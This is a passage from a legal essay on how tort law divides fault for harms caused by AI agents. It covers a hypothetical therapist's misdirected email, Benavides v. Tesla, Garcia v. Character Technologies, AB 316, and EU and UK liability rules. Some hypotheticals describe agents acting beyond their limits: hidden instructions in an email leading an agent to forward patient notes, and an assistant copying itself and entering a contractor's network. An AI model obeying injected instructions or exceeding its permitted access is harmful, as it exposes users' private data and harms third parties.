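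The argument also assumes that one party must bear all the responsibility. Suppose a burglar can reach a safe only through three doors, and three employees each forget to lock a different one. None of them could have let the burglar in alone, but each was careless and contributed to the break-in. A gap in responsibility remains if all three took reasonable care and the burglar got in anyway, but showing that no single person is wholly to blame does not prove that everyone took reasonable care.

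Mukherjee and Chang think the problem is worse when agents create other agents. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Copyright claims of this kind often require proof that the user knew about the copying, and her request was too general to prove that. In a negligence case, however, giving a powerful agent such a general request might itself be careless.

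### Several causes of one harm

Suppose a therapist uses an office assistant built on an AI agent. She types "Send Kim Tuesday's notes", meaning the minutes of a meeting with her accountant. The agent instead emails Kim a patient's session notes from that day. The deployer, a software company, had given the assistant access to patient files and outgoing email. The agent's developer had set it to send messages without asking, and the deployer had not changed that setting. Assume that a court lets the patient sue, which is uncertain because she has no physical injury, and values her harm at $100,000.

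Under the "but-for" test, each party's carelessness is a factual cause of the patient's harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The notes would have stayed private if the therapist had named the file, if the deployer had kept patient files away from outgoing email, or if the agent had asked her first and she had noticed the mistake. So all three caused the harm, and none can avoid liability by pointing out that the others did too.

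The test works badly when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the therapist approves every request on her screen without reading it. The developer can argue that a confirmation step would not have prevented the harm, because she would have clicked "yes". She can reply that her habit made no difference, because there was no confirmation step. If the court accepts both arguments, neither failure counts as a cause under the test. In the traditional example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and US courts generally treat both as causes. They are less consistent when the two causes are failures to act.

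### Acts that come later

A person who was careless early on may also argue that someone else's later act relieves them of liability. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause, and it usually has to be one the careless person had no good reason to expect.

The therapist typed her request after the developer and deployer had made their choices. But vague requests like hers are common, and they are one of the main reasons to make an agent ask before it sends anything. Her vagueness might reduce the companies' shares of the blame, but would be a weak reason to excuse them entirely. They would have a much better defence if she had deliberately used the assistant to expose a patient.

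An attack by an outsider is harder to classify. Suppose a stranger emails the therapist a message with hidden instructions for the agent to forward patient notes. The stranger has acted deliberately and probably criminally, which often helps parties who acted earlier avoid liability. But security researchers have warned about this kind of attack for years, and the danger is a reason to limit what an agent can read and send. A court could reasonably hold the companies liable as well.

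A developer might argue that the agent's own decision was a later act that broke the chain of causation. This argument should rarely succeed. If a developer was careless to let an agent send email unchecked, for example, a badly chosen email is the harm the developer should have guarded against.

### How the shares move

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the blame. Jurors follow no formula but consider how careless each party was and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. The figures below are illustrative, and another jury might choose different ones. Each row after the first changes one fact.

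| Fact | Therapist | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| The developer had told deployers to turn on confirmation for medical records | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| The developer's tests had shown the agent often attaching the wrong file, and it told nobody | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| The therapist had named the right file and the agent sent another | 0% | 55% | 45% |
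| The deployer had blocked patient files and the therapist removed the block | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| The agent showed her the patient's name and asked, and she clicked "yes" without reading | 65% | 35% | 0% |

The deployer has the largest share in the first row because it sold the assistant to therapists and knew what their files contained. A developer whose agent has thousands of uses may not know that. A clear warning moves blame to the deployer because it then had the information and the means to act on it. In the last row, the division of fault depends on how good the confirmation step was. If the screen had asked only "Send message?", the therapist could have read it carefully and still missed the mistake, and much of the blame would return to whoever designed the screen.

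The table rightly omits the agent, because it is not a legal person and has no money. If a jury assigned it 50% of the fault, the patient might be unable to collect half her damages from anyone.

How much the patient receives also depends on state law, which can matter more to her than the percentages if one party can't pay. In the first row, the deployer owes $45,000, the developer $35,000 and the therapist $20,000. If the deployer is bankrupt and each party pays only its own share, the patient loses $45,000. Under joint and several liability, which some states still use, she could collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which would then have to try to recover the other shares.

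### A distracted driver and Autopilot

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided fault for a crash between the driver and Tesla, which made his car's driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs claimed that the product was defective, not that Tesla was negligent, but a negligence case would have involved a similar dispute about what caused the crash and how to divide fault.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer within a lane and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. McGee pressed the accelerator, raising the car's speed from 45 miles an hour, Autopilot's limit on that road, to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.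 The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause, and it had good evidence. He had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking. He accepted that he, not the car, was responsible for reacting to a stop sign, and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

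Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless sent the design claim to a jury, because an injury can have several proximate causes. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid crashes. The plaintiffs' experts said that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that Tesla let people use it on roads it was not intended for. Tesla also had records that the system had shut McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, and that he often pulled over, put the car in park, and turned Autopilot back on. These records make it hard to argue that Tesla could not have expected his carelessness on the day of the crash.

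In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla therefore owes more than the full value of the harm, even though the jury assigned it only a third of the fault. McGee had settled separately, and Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

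The result depended on who was suing. Marquette University Law School notes that if McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, because a plaintiff who bears most of the fault usually can't recover damages. The therapist would also get nothing in most states if she clicked "yes" without reading and then sued over damage to her practice.

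Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). The verdict may not last, because Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber, a business federation that supports Tesla, argues in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety technology without adding several more.

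That argument is partly persuasive. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the company made the product, and even the plaintiffs' experts agreed that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. But the plaintiffs said General Motors already restricted its own system in this way. They also argued that a driver who trusted the car less would have watched the road more. Whatever the appeal court decides, the jury's 33% figure is a poor guide to later cases, because juries don't explain their percentages.

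### A chatbot, its maker and Google

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of how far back along the supply chain fault can go. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge decided which of her claims could continue. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so the decision did not establish what caused Setzer's death.

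The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia could continue with claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

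The defendants had argued that product liability law did not apply to Character.AI because it was a service. The judge treated the app as a product only in relation to its design, not the ideas and expressions in its conversations. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that, on her account, these design choices made the harmful conversations possible. This distinction matters for dividing fault because a plaintiff can identify who decided not to check ages even if nobody can explain why the model wrote a particular sentence.

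On negligence, the defendants said they owed Setzer no duty. Garcia conceded that they had no physical custody of him or control over him. She relied instead on the company's control over the app, but cited no authority for this. The judge still found a duty, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control.

Google neither made nor distributed the app, but under Florida law the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google had supplied computing services the app needed to run. The judge held that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue. An allegation that Character Technologies merely used technology similar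 to what Google had made public would not have been enough. By the same reasoning, a developer that helps a deployer adapt a model is more exposed to liability than one that only publishes its research.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding the company's wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge. She relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its earlier chatbot model, and the judge let this claim continue too.

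The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury divided the fault. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The agreement covered the company, both founders and Google, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The earlier order letting the case proceed can still help plaintiffs get past the first stage, but it does not show that they would win at trial. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned at the time that early victories like this one might offer "false hope".

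### Records that show whose choice mattered

In the Tesla case, the car's records helped both sides. They supported Tesla by showing that, about a minute before the crash, the car had warned that cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. But they also showed the 23 shut-outs, which helped the plaintiffs. Tesla (2025) sought a new trial, partly by arguing that the judge should not have admitted some of the data-related evidence.

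In the therapist's case, the patient's lawyers would want at least these records.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The request and each step the agent took | Whether vague wording led it to the wrong file |
| The history of its settings | Who chose to send without asking, and who could have changed this |
| The list of its permissions | Who connected patient files to outgoing email |
| The approval log | Whether anyone saw the message, and for how long |
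| The developer's tests and instructions | What the developer knew, and what it told the deployer |

These records show who made each choice but not always whether the choice made a difference, which replays can help establish. Suppose an expert restores the therapist's files and runs the agent 100 times with a clearer request, "Send Kim the minutes of Tuesday's meeting". If the agent sends the wrong file only 3 times, the vague wording probably caused the mistake. If it sends the wrong file 70 times, a clearer request would probably not have protected the patient, and the therapist's lawyer can argue that her vagueness was not a factual cause. The expert can then restore the original wording and add a confirmation step. That would test how the agent behaves but not how the therapist would have responded, so the lawyers would also need evidence about how carefully people read confirmation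 screens.

This works only with the same version of the agent, which the developer may have replaced by the time of the trial. Most of the records also belong to the defendants. A patient can usually demand them only after her case survives a motion to dismiss, and only if somebody kept them.

### The operational agency graph

Mukherjee and Chang propose organising this evidence under a framework they call "operational agency". Courts would examine three features of an AI system, each standing in for something the law looks for in people. How the system pursues goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The framework gives the system no legal status and is meant to help courts focus on the people whose choices shaped it.

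An "operational agency graph" places these features in a diagram of who influenced what, so that a court can trace and divide blame among developers, deployers, users and anyone who retrained the model. For the misdirected email, arrows might run to the agent from the developer (who chose the default setting), the deployer (who gave it access) and the therapist (who made the request), and from the agent to the email. If the agent's log shows that it had labelled the file "patient notes" before sending it, then the system had the information it needed to stop, and the companies could have added a rule that used it. That would be a reason to assign them more of the blame. If the file had no label and looked like meeting minutes, the therapist's wording would matter more.

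A diagram like this would help jurors see that one party's choice does not cancel another's. But before a court could rely on one to assign shares of fault, it would need evidence for each arrow, such as the replays described above, and an expert who could defend the method. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom noted that a "mere possibility" of causation is not enough. A court would also need a justified way to turn arrows into percentages. Two experts could agree on every arrow, yet one could assign the developer 20% of the fault and the other 50%, because the share depends partly on a judgement of how badly each party behaved.

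Treating an agent's ability to recognise medical records as a stand-in for foresight could also mislead a jury. Other things being equal, an agent with this ability is safer than one without it, yet a developer might look worse for having built the safer agent. The court should instead ask what the developer could reasonably have done with that ability. With this caution, the graph is a good way to present evidence, but jurors would still have to choose the numbers.

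### When nobody can say which agent acted

Dividing fault assumes that someone can identify the agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 where nobody can. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a group of cheap open-source agents, the home's voice assistant and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist. The record shows that an agent with a particular build number approved the connection, but nobody admits to having run it.

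The story concerns a crime, but the same confusion could affect a negligence claim. Suppose the agents had instead disrupted a neighbour's medical monitor, and he was injured. If one of the 18 copies of the assistant did it, he would not need to know which, because all of them have the same developer, deployer and user. His claim would be harder if the agent could have belonged to any of several companies, because each could argue that he had not shown, on the balance of probabilities, that its agent disrupted the monitor.

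California's highest court addressed a simpler version of this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could show that he was not responsible. The neighbour could use this reasoning if every company that might have been responsible was in court and had been careless, for example by letting its agents change other people's networks. It would help him much less if only one company had been careless, or if the agent might have belonged to someone nobody can find.

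Poor record-keeping doesn't solve the neighbour's problem either. A company that can't say what its agents did may have been careless, but that carelessness did not disrupt the monitor. It mainly affects proof, since a judge might let jurors draw conclusions from missing logs, particularly if the company destroyed them when it should have expected a lawsuit.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each act by an AI system to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out separate AI agents with stable goals, so that the law could penalise them directly. Dividing fault among people requires only the thin kind. Arbel and colleagues propose to provide both through an "A-corp", a new type of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. Every act on the company's behalf would carry a digital certificate that led back to the human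 owners.

This should work well for contracts and payments, because the other side can refuse to deal with an agent without a certificate. It would work less well for the events in the story, where the agents got into nearby networks by entering default passwords. A router that accepts a default password does not check for a certificate, so the neighbour would still depend on whatever logs the companies had kept.

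## Liability rules that do not depend on instructions or foresight

The neighbour whose monitor failed would have less to prove if he did not have to show that anyone was careless. Legislators and courts can replace parts of negligence law with rules that remove this requirement. Most disputes about harm from AI agents raise three questions: what people told the system to do, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and whether anyone failed to take care. Each rule in the table makes at least one of these questions less important.

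| Rule | What was it told? | Was the harm foreseeable? | Was anyone careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's ban on the autonomy defence | "Nobody told it to" is not a defence on its own | Still matters | Still matters |
| EU product liability | Does not matter | Matters mainly in one defence | Does not matter |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Does not matter | Matters when a court decides which activities qualify | Does not matter |

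Under all three, the plaintiff still has to connect the harm to the defendant's system. None of them would help the neighbour if he could not find out whose agent disrupted his monitor.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the resident of Abungu's house sued in California, neither the developer nor the deployer could escape liability by saying that the agent lit the stove by itself.

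According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant was known to have won with this argument. The committee's only example of an attempt was Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A group that supported the bill said the bill would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

The bill's opponents, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, which can be relevant to causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis notes that Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The final text lets defendants present evidence on all three points.

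The ban stops a developer from arguing that it is not responsible because the agent did the act. The developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do it, and can use the same logs as evidence. The judge would have to explain to the jury which conclusion they may not draw from those logs. The statute probably matters most when a developer argues that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, and it has little effect on a developer whose best argument concerns foreseeability.

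### Product defects in US law

In a product liability case, the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. US courts recognise manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings.

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one item differ from its design, such as a crack in a bottle. The manufacturer must pay for resulting injuries even if its quality control was excellent. This is the strictest part of US product liability, but it fits learning systems poorly. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copy that lit the stove did not differ from the rest. It also did not depart from a design for using stoves, because nobody had written one. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article that attributes part of this difficulty to the Restatement (Third), which defines a malfunction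 as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. According to the article, this definition in effect discards an older test based on what consumers expect.

Some states still use the older consumer expectations test, under which a product's design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A resident who asks an AI system for a warm kitchen does not expect it to turn on the stove while everyone is asleep, and a jury could decide this without knowing how the model works. The test is less useful for products so new that people have no settled expectations about them.

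Under the other main test, the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. This brings back foreseeability and the comparison of costs and benefits. In the earlier example of agents in 100,000 homes, adding a check before using a stove would cost $200,000 and prevent $2 million of harm, so leaving it out would be a design defect for much the same reason that it would be careless. The resident does benefit from not having to prove who at the company made the decision or what that person knew. But if the proposed alternative is a differently trained model, the resident would have to show that it would have behaved more safely.

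Developers also dispute whether software is a product, as the defendants did in *Garcia*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model state law to address this, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026). The act states that product liability law has produced inconsistent results for software, and it lists factors for deciding whether an advanced model is defective.

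The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would create liability for both developers and deployers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would cover defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties, and unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system was deployed. Requiring that such a defect be present at deployment could be a problem for systems that keep learning. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data.

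### The EU's revised directive

The EU dealt with both problems when it revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, whatever the developer specified. A company could not defend its home agent by showing that its specification never mentioned stoves, because people are entitled to expect a heating assistant not to start a fire.

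To apply this test, a court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any ability it has to keep learning. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Suppose a home agent was safe when the resident bought it, but it learned from the household's habits and six months later began using the stove. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The revised directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

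The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that its defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

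The development-risk defence makes foreseeability relevant again. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a manufacturer's failure to test does not help it establish the defence.

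Whether this defence succeeds can again depend on how specifically the danger is described. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no way to tell which bags were infected. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that agents sometimes reach their targets by dangerous means could not use the defence on the ground that it was unable to predict which agent would do so, or when. The defence could still protect a developer whose agent produced a toxic gas that no chemist had expected. Courts in EU countries don't have to follow the English decision, and member states may remove the defence for some kinds of product.

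Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, so PocketOS could not have recovered anything under it for its deleted database. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and data that they use for work even if they also use it privately.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. Under it, courts would in some cases have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The EU later dropped the proposal (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). If an agent destroys a business's data, the business therefore has to rely on its contracts and on national law, which often requires proof of fault.

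### English law after the UKJT statement

The UK has left the EU and has not adopted the revised directive. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how existing English law would apply to harm that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, and the UKJT published the final text on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects it to be persuasive.

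The UKJT comes close to California's position on acts that nobody directed. It considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Lighting a stove to warm a room is probably a foreseeable kind of act. But this wording refers to the kind of act, while the judges in *Hughes* considered the kind of harm. If an agent for sorting photographs began trading shares, the financial loss would be a familiar kind of harm, but the act might not be foreseeable.

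The UKJT thinks the developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable, because a model has so many possible uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee. That would leave more of the liability with the companies that build applications on these models. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls these companies the "squeezed middle", since they may be unable to pass the cost back to the developer by contract.

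English law offers injured people few remedies without proof of fault. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the UKJT thinks it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. The injured resident could probably claim under the Act if the home agent came built into a heater, but would probably need to prove negligence if it came as an app. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing this limit.

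A few organisations have duties they can't escape by delegating the work. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, explain the UKJT's example of a National Health Service hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust has to pay even if it took every reasonable step, and can then seek a contribution from the developer. This would help some patients whose doctors were not careless. It may not help a patient harmed by a well-made tool's occasional wrong answer, because the UKJT's example depends on a defect in the tool.

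### The case for strict liability

Under the common law, a person who keeps a tiger has to pay if it mauls a visitor, no matter how strong the cage was. A dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning, or having reason to learn, that the dog is unusually dangerous, and only for harm that results from that danger. An AI system that its developer can't reliably control is in some ways like a tiger, but most AI products do useful work and rarely hurt anyone, so the rule for dogs fits them better. Under that rule, a developer whose tests showed that an agent tended to break into outside systems would be strictly liable for later break-ins, but not for unrelated mistakes.

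US law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third), the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Foreseeability is much easier to prove here than in negligence, because the plaintiff has to show that the activity was known to be dangerous, but not that anyone could have expected this particular accident.

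Gabriel Weil argued in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities, which are subject to strict liability. Under negligence law, a company may owe nothing for harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Strict liability would make it pay for that harm, giving it a reason to look for safer methods or wait until it has found them.

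In the earlier example, a company spends $50,000 a year on confirming deletions, and its agent still causes $80,000 of harm a year. If the agent produces benefits worth $120,000 a year, it costs society $10,000 more than it is worth. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken due care pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it still gains $70,000 a year. A customer could argue that using the agent at all was careless, but that is hard to prove. Under strict liability, the company would lose $10,000 a year, so it would have to find a better safeguard or stop using the agent.

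The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines another model state law, under which a developer would be strictly liable only if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The law would cover only very capable general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would exempt deployers and users. A developer could not use as a defence that the model had acted on its own or in an unexpected way.

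This proposal still depends on foreseeability when a developer publishes its model's weights. The developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from other people's versions of the model only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. This limit makes sense because the developer has little control over what others do with the weights. The high thresholds are harder to justify from a victim's point of view, because the family of someone who died in an accident that killed 99 people would still have to rely on negligence or product liability law.

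### Objections to strict liability

One objection is that most uses of AI are safe, and strict liability could discourage even those that prevent harm. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 100 patients, who then die, and the doctors are careless in 20 of those cases. Under negligence law, they pay for 20 deaths. A new diagnostic tool then reduces the deaths to 50. If the tool's maker were strictly liable for every missed diagnosis, it would have to pay for 50 deaths, although its tool had saved 50 lives. It might charge hospitals enough to cover this, or not sell the tool. This is a good reason to limit strict liability to activities that remain very dangerous even when companies take care, as Weil and the Future of Life Institute would do in different ways.

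*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, an article summarised in the ALI Adviser, argues that broader liability would also raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. It argues that scholars who favour strict liability because negligence and defects are so hard to prove overlook how large this increase would be.

AI losses may also be expensive to insure because many of them could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer's average annual payout is $10 million. If the companies use different systems that fail independently, the total will be fairly close to that in most years. If they all use one model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would then need far more money in reserve and would have to charge higher premiums.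 But the losses would be just as large under negligence law, and victims would bear more of them.

Strict liability also works badly if the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $500 million a year. Liability would therefore give it a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

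Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same kind of failure could have led to a disaster. In this example, if the developer caused 20 such incidents a year, courts would have to add $475 million to each award to make up the difference. If each incident did $1 million of harm, that would be 475 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach even ten times. Courts would find it even harder to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil's reasoning is sound in principle, but awards of this size would probably require a change in the law, and regulation may be a better way to deal with the largest risks.

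### Tying liability to the reason for the failure

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a rule between negligence and strict liability. It argues that AI systems make errors nobody can foresee, and that this "foreseeability gap" causes many of the hard problems in applying tort law to them. The rule would base liability on why the system failed, and would require developers to prioritize tracking where the parts of their work came from.

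Under such a rule, a court considering the stove fire might trace the accident to its source without having to decide what anyone should have predicted. If the developer had rewarded the agent only for room temperature, the source would be the training, and the developer could be liable even if nobody had foreseen a stove fire. If the deployer had connected the stove without telling the developer, the source would be that connection.

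This rule has a clear advantage over arguing about levels of description, but it replaces a question about foresight with one about causes, which can be just as hard. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of its own models. An accident may also have several causes, as the Hugging Face attack probably did. The rule would need a fallback for cases where nobody can find the cause. One option is to hold a company liable if it failed to keep records that would have shown the cause.

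### The US proposals

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, this describes strict liability. But Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules, and those laws usually require proof of fault, a defect or intent.

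At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough to deal with new technology, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He still recommended new legislation. One proposal, reported in LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, was strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. This would help a patient injured when an agent disabled a hospital, but not a company that lost only data or money.

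Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill would remove the need to prove that a developer intended an attack but, much like negligence law, would still make liability depend on knowledge and care. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. The bill also carries criminal penalties, so executives could face prison over something they should have known, which is a low standard for a serious crime. Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse described it a day later as planned.

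Representative Lori Trahan's proposal goes further. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would remove the hardest part of a negligence claim for the window supplier or a hacked company, if the final bill covered financial losses.

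A Senate bill under negotiation in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An earlier Senate draft would also have overridden state rules on AI, while allowing negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Such a law could displace AB 316, depending on its final wording. Injured people would then be worse off unless the federal claims were at least as good as the state rules they replaced.

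### The American Law Institute's project

State judges will keep deciding most of these cases under the common law unless Congress acts. The American Law Institute is preparing guidance for them, titled *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project it approved in October 2024. The law professor Mark Geistfeld, who leads the work with Ramakrishnan, said when it began that there were not yet enough cases to summarise in a Restatement, so the Institute is drafting principles based on existing tort law.

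The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. It would address the burns in Abungu's house, but probably not the supplier's lost money or the patient's leaked notes. Only the Institute's members and project participants can read the drafts, so the project has no public position yet on how specifically a developer must foresee a harm. Ramakrishnan's own work defends negligence as the main basis for governing advanced models, but the Institute's members may not agree. The project's advisers include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as judges, professors and lawyers who represent injured people.
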